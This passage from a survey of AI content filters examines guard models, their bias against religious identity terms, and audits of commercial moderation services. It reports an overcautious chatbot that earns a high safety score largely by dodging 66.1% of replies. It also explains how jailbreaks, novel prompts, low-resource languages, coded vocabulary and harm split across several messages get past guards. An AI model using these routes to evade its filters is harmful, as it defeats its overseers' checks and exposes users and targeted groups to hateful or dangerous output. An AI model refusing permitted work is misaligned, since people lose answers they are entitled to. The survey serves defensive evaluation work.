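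None of the bots in the experiment changed the subject, so it doesn't show that balance works better than avoidance. It also covered only politics. The topic classifier missed 14.9% of the political test messages, and some of the retrieved facts were barely relevant. For example, a bot answered a remark about how Alaska would vote with a general sentence about the 2016 election. An encyclopedia passage might help someone who wants to know why Sikhs wear turbans, but it would do little for someone deciding whether to leave a faith. Generators now write far better than these bots did, so a balanced reply no longer has to be a pasted passage. But the filter must still let that reply through, even though a balanced account of a religious dispute contains the words that classifiers tend to flag.

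### How a group's name becomes a warning sign

An identity term is a word that names a group of people, such as "Jewish" or "Muslim". Classifiers learn to distrust these words in stages:

1. Developers collect hateful text for training, and much of it is about groups that people often attack.
2. They collect harmless text from other places, such as small talk or encyclopedia discussions, where those groups come up less often.
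3. In the combined data, the group's name appears mostly in hateful examples. Training lowers the loss, so it rewards the classifier for treating the name as a clue.
4. In live use, most sentences with the name are harmless, but the classifier still scores them highly.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 texts containing the word "Muslim", and 800 of them are hateful because the collectors searched for abuse. If the rest of a sentence gives no clue, a score of 0.8 minimises the classifier's loss. In live traffic, perhaps 20 in 1,000 such sentences are hateful, but the classifier's scores still reflect the proportion in the training set. At a threshold of 0.7, it would flag "My Muslim neighbour keeps bees."

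The same calculation applies to OpenAI's trouble with the phrase "all immigrants", where 17 of 21 examples were hateful, a share of 0.81. Markov and colleagues trace the examples to HateCheck, whose sentences were written to expose mistakes of this kind but helped cause one when used as training data.

In 2018, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw described this problem in a classifier for toxic comments, which flagged statements such as "I'm gay". They tried to correct it by balancing the training data. Hateful text in a dataset can also come from very few people. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) points to a widely used dataset in which one author wrote 90% of the racist tweets, so a classifier trained on it may learn that person's writing habits along with the names of the groups.

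Guard models start from general language models, which already have associations before anyone labels an example. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) recounts early research on a language model that often continued a prompt about Muslims with violence. When the same prompt mentioned Jews, Christians, Buddhists or others instead, it did so 5% to 15% of the time. Later researchers found that after developers had corrected the explicit bias, some of it came back when a prompt contained common Muslim first names instead of the word "Muslim". Correcting bias only for a list of identity terms can miss associations like these.

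Looking for such associations one word at a time is slow. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) instead collects up to 5,000 harmless comments that a model labels toxic, each under ten words and free of offensive terms. The same model then describes the likely speaker and situation for each comment. Subjects that recur across these descriptions may be ones the model associates with harm. The descriptions are only the model's guesses, so they suggest causes but don't prove them.

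### Repair with paired templates

The usual fix is to train the classifier on pairs of sentences that differ only in their subject. OpenAI's team wrote templates such as "[subject] is narrow-minded" and filled in either a group, such as Latinos, or an object, such as "black blanket". They labelled the sentences about groups hateful and those about objects harmless. Neither "black" nor "narrow-minded" predicts the label on its own, so training pushes the classifier to use the combination of words.

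In OpenAI's comparison of training sets, these 69,000 synthetic examples raised the area under the precision–recall curve for hate from 0.417 to 0.551. That was a little under a third of the total gain when live samples were also added. This measure covers all hateful content, so it doesn't show how many false alarms on identity terms went away. Markov and colleagues write that they could not fully remove the bias and that the word "gay" could still raise the hate score.

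The templates also leave out the distinction that matters most for religion, between insulting believers and criticizing a belief. A pair such as "Hindus are narrow-minded", which insults people, and "the blanket is narrow-minded", which is nonsense, doesn't cover "the caste rules in this text are narrow-minded". A developer who wants to protect criticism of doctrine has to write pairs in which the target changes from believers to a belief.

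Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) show in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* that a repair that works on templates may not carry over to real text. For each group, they divided the false-positive rate on harmless text about that group by the rate on all harmless text. A ratio above 1 means that text about the group is wrongly flagged more often than average. On a public template-based test, OpenAI's filter had a ratio of 0.0 for Christian text and 0.1 for text about other faiths. On ordinary online text, the ratio for other faiths was 2.19. The filter's overall false-positive rate on that text was about 20%, so it wrongly flagged roughly 44% of harmless texts about other faiths.

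The templates had none of the politics, anger, quotations and scripture that come with real religious writing. They worked on the bare names of religions, but for gay and straight people the filter's ratios were 3.59 and 1.83 even on the template test.

### Testing the cases separately

A functional test checks a classifier on short sentences grouped by the skill they require, such as recognising a neutral mention, a negated insult or a quotation that the speaker condemns. HateCheck, published in 2021, is the best known. It scores each group separately, so a developer can see, for example, that a filter handles neutral mentions well but fails on quoted hatred. Hartmann and colleagues report that the Perspective API did better on HateCheck than the research models of the time, but had trouble with negation and with counter-speech, in which people answer hatred and often repeat some of it.

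HateCheck's seven target groups include Muslims but not Jews, Hindus or Christians. The training data for OpenAI's classifier also contained HateCheck sentences, so a good score on HateCheck would be weak evidence that the classifier performs well on new text.

The sentences are also short and mostly clear-cut, and a small bias may not show in a clear case. *MIRAGE* (2026), a test of anti-Muslim bias in recent language models, uses a borderline case. A model acting as a moderator reads a report that someone made an off-hand comment at a public meeting. Some people there felt uncomfortable, nobody reported a specific threat, and the post has received 12 complaints. The model must choose whether to remove the post, send it to a person for review or keep it. Only the words that identify the speaker change between versions. The researchers adjusted the details until the choice between keeping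 and reviewing was so close that even a slight bias against Muslims could change it.

### What audits found for different faiths

Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. The worst result came from Google's service on ToxiGen, a set of mostly machine-written statements about groups. It flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jews as toxic. Only 200 were toxic, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

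The team also measured the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold. This is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing. For each group, half the texts concerned that group and half came from the whole dataset. HateXplain contains short posts, and Civil Comments longer comments.

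| Service | Jews, HateXplain | Muslims, HateXplain | Jews, Civil Comments | Muslims, Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83% | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Google | 31% | 42% | 58% | 57% |
| Microsoft | 78% | 78% | 67% | 63% |
| OpenAI | 93% | 93% | 77% | 74% |
| Perspective | 90% | 90% | 93% | 89% |

On HateXplain, Google's service usually scored the harmless text higher than the harmful text. OpenAI's service was the best at ranking the short posts but did much worse on the longer comments. A developer choosing a filter for essays about Judaism would therefore learn little from a test on tweets. The services may also have changed since 2024, so the table is better evidence of how much they can differ than of which one to buy now.

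Proebsting and colleagues looked only at harmless text and used a regression to separate the effect of religion from the effects of other features, such as the text's length and the other groups it mentions. The figures below are their coefficients converted to odds ratios. A value of 3 means the tag for that religion triples the odds of a false alarm.

| Filter | Text about Christianity | Text about other religions |
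|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Anthropic | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| Llama Guard | 0.8 | 5.4 |

All the services in the study treated harmless text about non-Christian religions worse than comparable text, and those that reported categories were more likely to mark it as hate than they were text about Christianity. The study puts all these religions in one group, so it doesn't show whether the services treat text about Buddhists better than text about Muslims. Jigsaw's Perspective was the least biased overall. Its worst ratio for any group was 1.58, which suggests that Jigsaw's years of work on identity terms had helped.

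Some of the "false alarms" may have been correct. The researchers read 50 of OpenAI's false alarms on ordinary online text and found that 17 concerned religion and 23 contained biased remarks about a named group. All 50 were labelled in the dataset as text that should not be flagged. A stricter labeller would have flagged some of them, which would lower the filter's false-positive rate.

Harmless text about non-Christian faiths scored highly in the "Religion & Belief" category of Google's service. That category detects a topic, as Facebook's classifier did, so a customer who treats every high score as a sign of harm will block harmless text such as sermons.

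How a filter treats believers can also depend on which company made it. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave seven systems more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups, and the systems often scored identical sentences very differently. PsyPost reports that one model gave a hateful statement about Christians a very high score, while another scored it much lower. The Annenberg School for Communication, where the researchers work, says Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated a slur as harmful even in a sentence praising the group, while other systems gave more weight to the overall meaning. Either choice is defensible, but a filter that always blocks the slur will also block a victim who repeats it to describe an attack.

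### An audit of data filters and guard models

A group can be missing from a generator's output even before any output filter runs, because developers use data filters to remove unwanted text from its training data. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues examined four data filters (two word lists and two classifiers) and three guard models on sentences from the web.

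The audit covered gender and region of origin, and left religion to future work. It is useful here because it tests whether current systems flag sentences more often when they mention a group. The table gives the share of sentences that each guard model flagged, out of those that at least one data filter had already flagged.

| Guard model | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Western Asia | Central America |
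|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% | 7.5% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% | 24.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% | 38.7% | 98.7% |

Stranisci and colleagues describe the pattern as the erasure of marginalised groups. The sentences they compare differ in more than the group mentioned, which weakens the comparison. A list of sexual vocabulary flagged 99.3% of the Central American sentences, while one of the hate classifiers flagged 0.4% of them. Most of those sentences were probably sexual text, so the guard models may have reacted to the sexual content rather than the region. Only a test that swaps the name and changes nothing else can separate the two causes.

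The low figures for Western Asia show the risk of using places as proxies for faiths. The region includes Turkey, Iraq and Saudi Arabia, so one might expect suspicion of Islam to produce high rates there. The figures measure how the guards treat text that mentions those countries, which is hardly any evidence of how they treat the word "Muslim".

Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and said whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the data filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these aren't ordinary false-alarm rates. There were also only two readers, and they gave the same answer 85% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. Their reasons for keeping a text included political viewpoint, practical information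 and personal testimony. A convert's memoir or a survivor's account of a massacre could need protection as personal testimony.

The four data filters also let hatred through. All four passed 2,948 sentences that MD-Judge flagged for toxic content or harmful portrayals of groups. Some of those flags will be false alarms, so the true misses are fewer, but nobody has counted them.

### Hatred without a slur

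Implicit hate speech avoids slurs and threats, and includes sarcasm, stereotypes and coded references. The 2024 tests used Civil Comments, which contains mostly explicit abuse, and ToxiGen, which contains mostly implicit statements, and they show how much harder implicit hate speech is to catch. The test figures cover all groups together.

| Service | Missed in Civil Comments | Missed in ToxiGen | False alarms in ToxiGen |
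|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.1% | 51.9% | 7.2% |
| Google | 1.8% | 35.5% | 39.1% |
| Microsoft | 28.1% | 63.9% | 16.4% |
| OpenAI | 25.6% | 33.2% | 5.6% |
| Perspective | 20.9% | 75.4% | 1.2% |

The 33.2% miss rate given for OpenAI's service is doubtful, because the service's published accuracy of 70.3% on a test with equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts would imply a miss rate of about 54%.

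Perspective let three-quarters of the toxic statements through, but it ranked toxic statements above harmless ones 83% of the time, so part of its failure comes from a threshold that suits open insults. Site operators worried about polite bigotry could lower the threshold to catch more of it, but they would also flag more harmless statements. Google's service shows this tradeoff in Civil Comments, where it missed the fewest hateful texts but flagged 58.4% of the harmless ones.

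Hartmann and colleagues describe a study by Mihaljević and Steffen, which found that the Perspective filter recognised antisemitism only at a very basic level. It struggled with implicit antisemitism and often flagged people who were arguing against antisemitism. Someone who quotes a conspiracy theory to refute it has to repeat its vocabulary, which a believer can avoid by hinting.

The two repairs also conflict. Teaching a classifier to ignore the word "Jews" reduces false alarms on Jewish history, but that word may be the only clue that a sentence about who really owns the newspapers is antisemitic and not just a complaint about the press. The classifier has to learn which claims about a group are slanders, and it needs examples of each slander to do so, such as those from the adversarial rounds at Facebook.

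### When raters disagree

All these error rates depend on labels that people dispute. In a 2016 study, Waseem, amateur annotators and expert annotators agreed only 14% of the time. On religious topics, a rater's own faith is an obvious source of disagreement.

*Mod-Guide* (2026) collected 53 examples of speech that Hindus living among a Muslim majority found insensitive. The researchers asked for cases that members of the majority tended to dismiss or that moderators had overlooked after they were reported. One was a post by a Muslim user that reflected Islam's prohibition on worshipping idols. The writer saw this as a tenet of faith, but the Hindu participants, who regard an idol as a medium for worship, saw it as an insult to their practice. Distinguishing criticism of a doctrine from attacks on believers doesn't settle the case, because the post states one religion's doctrine and disparages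 another's.

When raters split along religious lines, a majority vote would nearly always go against the minority. If a tenth of the raters are Hindu and all of them object to a post that nobody else objects to, a random panel of five will have a Hindu majority less than 1% of the time, but 41% of panels will include at least one Hindu. Keeping each rater's label, instead of only the majority's, preserves those objections. Markov and colleagues cite work by Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran that did this and matched or beat the usual method, while also showing which texts people were likely to dispute. A filter could send those texts to a human reviewer or do something milder than block them.

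Raters also need to know a language's religious idioms, which takes more than knowing its grammar. Hartmann and colleagues note that classifiers often do worse outside English, with Hindi and Arabic among the languages studied. *God says we are right!* (2026), a study of religion and propaganda on Arabic social media, recommends that platforms work with religious scholars to set standards for religious text and develop tools that take context into account. Scholars can tell a common blessing from a coded threat, but an outside contractor may not be able to. Scholars are still a poor choice as the only judges, because they have a stake in what counts as legitimate criticism of doctrine, and few of them speak for dissenters or people who have left the faith.

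A social media moderator who removes something like the idol post silences a believer stating his creed. An output filter avoids this problem because a chatbot has no creed of its own. A developer can let the generator explain that Islam forbids the worship of idols and that Hindus understand their images differently, but block a reply that calls Hindu worship false in the chatbot's own voice. This rule still depends on the classifier recognising whether a reply asserts a view or attributes it to someone else, which guard models often get wrong.

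## Why harmful outputs still get through

A classifier is most reliable on texts like those it was trained on, so most of the harmful texts it misses differ from its training data in wording, language or date. It misses others because no single text it receives contains the harm, or because it fails in the same cases as the generator. Each of these causes can be partly fixed.

### Shortcuts in place of meaning

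Training rewards a classifier for using shortcuts, which are clues that correlate with the label but aren't what makes a text harmful. A classifier that relies on shortcuts will miss harmful texts that lack them. It can also flag harmless texts that contain them, such as texts that name a religion.

OpenAI's probing test looked for shortcuts in its classifier by cutting training texts to about 16 characters on average while keeping their scores high. Markov and colleagues compared the fragments with other companies' classifiers and keyword lists, and estimated that 97% were really unsafe. The other 3% included stray punctuation, memorised passages and pieces of words with altered spelling. In one case, an insult had spaces between its letters, and the score came to depend on the last two letters, which mean nothing by themselves.

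The 97% figure is evidence that false alarms are rare, but it provides little information about misses, because the test covered only texts that already scored highly. If 16 characters are enough for a high score, a text that expresses the same contempt in other words may get a low one.

Guard models can also use the prompt as a shortcut when they judge a reply. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) had Llama Guard 3 judge both the prompt and the reply in each exchange. When both were harmful, the guard flagged the prompt but passed the reply in 16% of exchanges. Hiding the prompt while the guard judged the reply raised that share to 26%. When a harmless prompt had produced a harmful reply, the guard misjudged over 99% of exchanges, often passing both the prompt and the reply. This is a serious weakness in an output filter, but the figure probably overstates it. The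 team counted "sensitive" prompts as harmless and "sensitive" replies as harmful, so some of these exchanges were disputed cases.

The usual fix is to train on harmful and harmless texts that share the same words. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a classifier for prompts, divides harm into narrow subcategories and lists the vocabulary each shares with legitimate uses. For arson, this vocabulary includes "accelerant" and "ignition point", which fire investigators also use. A language model then writes harmful prompts and harmless counterparts in the same style. Nearly half of the 1.26 million training records are harmless texts that closely resemble harmful ones. Training on these pairs stops the classifier from treating "accelerant" as proof of arson, but it doesn't help the classifier recognise a harmful request that avoids the expected vocabulary.

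### Prompts unlike any benchmark

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented a request as business or research. Young reports that every guard was less accurate on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard, the most accurate guard overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8%.

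Part of the drop comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the new ones were. A guard that passed everything would therefore score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. The last two columns of the table correct for this by using Young's figures to estimate the share of harmful prompts each guard caught. The ranges allow for any result on the 10 harmless new prompts.

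| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 57.5% | 29.7% | about 33% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

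The three strongest guards lose much of their recall on the new prompts, while Llama Guard 3 catches roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both the public and new sets. High scores on the public prompts were therefore a poor guide to performance on the new ones. The guards may have been trained on the public prompts, but Young acknowledges that the test can't prove this because the new prompts also differ in style.

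The new prompts are also few, and the study's own team wrote them in styles it expected to succeed. Some are hardly harmful. One published example is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?", which a company's security trainer might well ask. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a guard that lets such a question through may be correct.

One proposed fix is to have the guard reason before giving a verdict. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) compared such a guard with others trained on the same dataset, and the reasoning guard did best in five of six tests on datasets it had not been trained on. Those were established datasets, so the result doesn't show how the guard would handle newly invented requests. Moving to a newer guard may not help, because Kang and colleagues found that newer versions in a series cover more kinds of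 harm but don't always do better on the common ones.

### Languages the classifier barely knows

A multilingual language model represents sentences with similar meanings in similar ways across languages, so a classifier built on such a model and trained mainly in English can catch some harmful outputs in other languages. This works less well for languages with little text in the model's original training data.

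*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss in ten African languages. The team started from questions by 155 experts, including religious leaders, in six African countries. GPT-5 wrote a policy for each question, and other models wrote one conversation that followed the policy and one that broke it. They machine-translated the results and discarded poor translations. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

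| Guard model | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| NeMoGuard | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

PolyGuard, built for 17 languages, had a low score to begin with, but its score did not drop. Both gpt-oss-safeguard models did better when the policy stayed in English, so a developer using them might translate only the conversation's labels and examples and keep the rules in English. DynaGuard did better with a translated policy, so developers have to test this for each guard.

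*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated guards in ten African languages. Nearly half had an F1 of 53.1% or less at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones, when guessing would score about 50%. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harm, while the other guards tended to flag too much. The generators' replies in these languages were often too garbled to help someone seeking harm. This accidental protection will disappear as generators improve in these languages, and the filter will then have more harmful outputs to catch.

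Guards can fail because they lack cultural knowledge as well as because they handle some languages poorly. Across 20 guards, Tasawong and colleagues found scores 5 to 6 points lower in seven Southeast Asian languages than in English, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. On replies about local taboos, scores fell by about 21 points, even when the text was in English. Translation therefore won't fix a guard that lacks information about what a community regards as sacrilege.

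Generators' own refusals seem to carry over between languages better. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* found that two models' safeguards performed within about 10% to 15% of their English results in other languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data.

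Developers can extend a guard's coverage without collecting data in every language. *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages by similarity and trains on translations into 13 of them. Azime and colleagues trained a classifier with 270 million parameters on African data. It was competitive with much larger guards, though it still did better in English. *SEA-Guard* (2026) explains that translated data isn't enough for Southeast Asia because machine translation is poor for many of the region's languages and the English originals often leave out local traditions, history and places.

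### Language that changes after training

In Britain, "gammon" once meant only ham and is now also a political insult. A classifier trained before the change would have learned only the food meaning, so it could miss the insult. Changes like this are called drift, and they are hard to measure.

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from each year between 2017 and 2022. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60, mostly because the share of hateful posts in the sample fell, and hardly at all because the model missed more of them. One model never correctly flagged a hateful post, and its scores on the harmless posts imply that the hateful share fell from about 50% to 29%. With those shares, GPT-4o's published scores imply that it caught about 81% of hateful posts in both years, while its false-positive rate rose from about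 31% to 36%.

Their second experiment avoids this problem by replacing one word in a sentence with a newly coined synonym. Six of the 20 models changed their verdict more than 10% of the time, and GPT-4o did so in 9.4% of cases. Most of the new words were ordinary, such as "doomscrolling", so the test measures how easily new vocabulary changes a verdict, not how well models recognise new slurs.

Further rounds of adversarial training didn't help. In the four-round hate-speech project, the classifiers changed 3.5% of their verdicts after the first round and 6.5% after the fourth. Annotators can only write attacks using the language that exists when they write them.

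The evidence on jailbreaks is clearer because researchers have counted misses directly. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of prompts from early 2023. When they left it unchanged, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. They then retrained it every week on its own labels, with no new human labels. This cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and worked as well as having people label everything.

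Self-labelling works when each new jailbreak is a small change from an old one, because the detector still recognises the altered version and can train on it to recognise the next. If an attack is entirely new, the detector labels it harmless and trains on that mistake. The experiment also assumed attackers were not adapting to the detector.

To catch new attacks, Piet and colleagues built a monitor that tests whether a suspected jailbreak works. It separates the jailbreak from the request, attaches the jailbreak to other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether the generator answers them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, more than the retrained detector did, but it caught some unfamiliar attacks that the detector had missed.

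Groups also coin words to keep outsiders from understanding them. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) studied a white supremacist forum and a misogynist one. Llama 3.3 misread a phrase that meant committing mass murder as a description of distress. It correctly defined words from the misogynist forum 44.7% of the time when given only the word, and 90.3% of the time when also given ten posts containing it. Supplying examples therefore works well, but someone has to notice the word and collect the posts first.

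### Harm spread over several messages

A filter that judges each exchange separately can miss harm that is only apparent when the exchanges are read together. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a list of Muslim-owned shops in a town, then for a table of their addresses, and later for a leaflet headed "Don't shop at these addresses". A visitor looking for food might send the first request, a delivery firm the second and a consumer group the third, so the filter would have no good reason to block any of them. Lowering the threshold for blocking wouldn't help much, because it would also block the visitor and the delivery firm.

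The filter has to judge the conversation as a whole, which takes more computing. If it rereads everything after each of 40 equally long messages, it processes 820 messages' worth of text instead of 40, unless it can reuse earlier calculations. Reading long texts in sections, as HaloGuard does in the background, limits the computing needed but can put relevant parts in different sections. Users can also evade any filter that judges one conversation at a time by starting a new conversation for each request.

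There is little good data on how often attackers split a harmful request across several messages. The workers who used the conversation to fool Facebook's 2019 classifier wrote replies that were offensive in context rather than splitting up a request. Young tested only single messages. Piet and colleagues left out attacks over several messages, partly because single messages already work and take less effort.

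The closest fix comes from work on agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. *UniGuard* (2026) trains a guard to judge records of an agent's steps as well as single prompts and replies. Its F1 on ordinary prompts and replies changed by only 0.35 points on average, so a guard can learn to judge longer records without getting much worse at short ones. It is still harder to recognise harm in a series of steps that are each harmless on their own than to recognise a single harmful step.

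### When the generator and the classifier share a weakness

The share of outputs that are harmful and reach the user is the product of two probabilities:

P(harm gets through) = P(generator writes it) × P(classifier misses it, given that the generator wrote it)

If a generator writes something hateful once in 1,000 replies and the classifier misses 10% of hateful text, one reply in 10,000 will be hateful and get through. But the 10% is usually measured on a test set, and the miss rate may be higher on the generator's own replies. A classifier built from the same model as the generator may miss slurs that the generator also doesn't recognize as slurs. If it missed 80% of replies containing them, it would let through eight times as many of those replies as it would at a 10% miss rate.

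Shared training data is one source of this weakness. De Kock and colleagues note that developers typically remove toxic text before training a language model, which makes the model less likely to produce such text but may also make it worse at understanding extremists' language. A guard built on that model starts with the same difficulty, which instructions can't easily fix. When Tasawong and colleagues told models to consider local norms, a model with extensive Southeast Asian training data gained 7.3 points on prompts in the region's languages, while Llama 3.3 lost 2.7 and GPT-4o lost 1.5.

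Guards can also act like chat models and answer a prompt instead of classifying it. In Young's test, two guards did this in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. Some of those answers contained the harmful material the guard was supposed to block.

Using a guard from another company helps only if it makes different mistakes. In Young's test, 291 prompts, most of them harmful, were misclassified by at least seven of the ten guards. If the guards' mistakes on harmful prompts had been independent, their individual error rates would have produced only about 140 such failures. Some prompts are harder or have doubtful labels, so a common origin need not explain the whole excess. Neither Young nor Tasawong and colleagues tested whether a guard does worse on output from a generator in its own family. A developer can test this by having people label a random sample of the generator's real output and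 comparing several guards on it.

### Attackers who adapt

These repairs deal with weaknesses that someone has already identified, while a determined attacker looks for others. A developer who has found and fixed ten jailbreaks doesn't know whether one more remains or thousands. Even if new discoveries become rare, the testers may only have run out of ideas.

Failed attacks provide weaker assurance than they seem to. Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts and none succeeds. The highest success rate p that is reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, comes from:

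(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.3%

At that rate, another 1,000 attempts of the same kind would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. The calculation applies only to attempts like the testers' own, so an attacker who tries something else could succeed more often.

Defenders of filters reply that a filter only has to make attacks take more effort than they are worth, not stop every one. If each attempt takes time t and succeeds with probability p, the average time needed for a success is t ÷ p. If an attempt takes one minute, cutting the success rate from one in ten to one in 1,000 raises that average from 10 minutes to nearly 17 hours. Hardly anyone would spend that long getting a chatbot to insult Sikhs, since they could write the insult themselves.

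The argument is weaker when attackers can share a working jailbreak. If 500 people use the same one, those 17 hours average out to about two minutes per person. Piet and colleagues concentrated on reusable jailbreaks partly for this reason. Automation also reduces the effort each attempt takes, and someone who wants instructions for a weapon may be willing to spend 17 hours on one complete answer. Making attacks more laborious therefore works best against harms that need many successes, such as a campaign of hateful posts, provided the developer can detect the attempts and retrain the filter before the campaign achieves its aim.

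## Compared with fixed rules and with training the generator

People who distrust output filters usually recommend either fixed rules, because clever arguments can't change what a rule blocks, or training the generator so that it doesn't write harmful text. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue for a version of the second in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They think refusal training and classifiers come too late, because jailbreaks can still bring out dangerous knowledge that a generator has learned.

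Each alternative beats a retrained classifier on some measures. Rules are cheaper and easier to inspect. Some kinds of training keep working after a company releases a model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone can then use to run it. But most people who call an alternative stronger mean that less harm reaches the user. Rules do poorly on that measure, and the filter did better than training in the direct comparisons, which date from 2020 and 2021.

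### Word lists, patterns and known files

A fixed rule always treats the same output the same way, without estimating how likely that output is to be harmful. The simplest is a word list, which blocks any output that contains a listed word. Patterns, such as the regular expressions that researchers tried against jailbreaks, can also catch common misspellings of a slur.

Developers can block images and videos that match known harmful files. A program reduces each confirmed harmful file to a short code, called a hash, and blocks any new file with the same hash. An ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes. Many services therefore use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture, and block any file whose hash is close enough to that of a known harmful file.

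Xu and colleagues tested word lists on Facebook's chatbot in 2020. The bot built ten candidate replies at once, word by word, and the program dropped a candidate as soon as it contained a listed word. The team had the bot reply to 2,000 Reddit conversations and ran an older safety classifier on the replies. The classifier flagged 10.0% of replies without a list, 9.1% with one list, and 7.9% with another. The drop from 10.0% to 9.1% is 18 replies, which could be chance. Blocking a list of gendered words, which aren't abusive, gave 9.4%.

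The lists kept the listed words out of the bot's replies. But only 1.7% of the unprotected bot's replies had contained a listed word, so most of the offensive content was already in ordinary words. When the program blocked one wording, the bot could also produce another with the same meaning. A list would have affected more of the replies from GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, because 5.7% of them contained a listed word.

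Word lists also block harmless text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used one to look for material on biological threats in a generator's training data. A language model drew up the list from 24,453 scientific documents, and the filter flagged any text containing two or more of the terms. It flagged 9.36% of documents in the data for the final stage of training, and a classifier then cleared nearly half of those.

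Rules work better when the developer knows exactly what to block. A classifier with 90% recall will miss about one in ten confirmed abuse images, while a hash list catches every exact copy of an image on it. But a hash list can't catch new images, and most of the images that OpenAI's abuse-image classifier flagged with high confidence at fal were ones nobody had recorded before.

Rules are also predictable. A developer can tell a blocked user which word caused the block, and adding words to the list doesn't let through anything it blocked before. A retrained classifier can pass messages that the previous version would have caught, as one of Facebook's did. Rules also take very little computation. O'Brien and colleagues' list cleared more than 90% of documents with simple text searches on ordinary processors.

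### Four ways to train the generator

#### Filtering the training data

A generator learns to write by predicting the next word in a large collection of text, and it learns to write abuse from the abusive parts. One remedy is to score every document with a classifier, delete those that score above a threshold, and train the generator from scratch on the rest.

What to delete is less obvious. Xu and colleagues compared two ways of filtering the training data for a small chatbot. One removed an exchange if either the message or the reply triggered the classifier, and the other removed everything by any author who triggered it in more than 12% of posts. Removing exchanges discarded 30% of the data and cut the share of flagged replies from 15.9% to 5.8%. Removing authors discarded 70% but cut the share only to 11.1%, because it kept theposts of people who were abusive only occasionally. The difference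 disappeared after the team fine-tuned both chatbots on friendly conversation.

Rathi and Radford go further and filter single tokens, so that a long document with one dangerous paragraph can lose only that paragraph. The simplest form changes the training loss:

L = − Σ mₜ · log p( xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁ )

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 0 if the classifier flagged that token and 1 otherwise. The generator still receives the flagged tokens as input but is not trained to predict them. A stricter form replaces each flagged token with a blank placeholder, so the generator never receives the original token.

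#### Replacing harmful targets with safe replies

A chatbot that has seen only clean text has no good example to follow when a user is abusive, and chatbots of 2020 often copied what the user had just said. Xu and colleagues therefore kept the abusive messages and changed the replies:

1. A classifier scores each training exchange.
2. If the user's message or the reply triggers the classifier, a program replaces the reply with a change of subject.
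3. The team mixes the altered exchanges with ordinary ones and chooses how much weight each kind gets.
4. The generator trains on the mixture and then runs without the classifier.

At the lowest weight the team tried in the third step, the classifier flagged 7.5% of the bot's replies to Reddit conversations, and the bot changed the subject 0.2% of the time. At the highest weight, the classifier flagged only 0.9% of replies, but the bot changed the subject 66.1% of the time. Some of those conversations were abusive enough to justify changing the subject, but a bot can get an excellent safety score mainly by not answering.

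#### Learning from preferences or written principles

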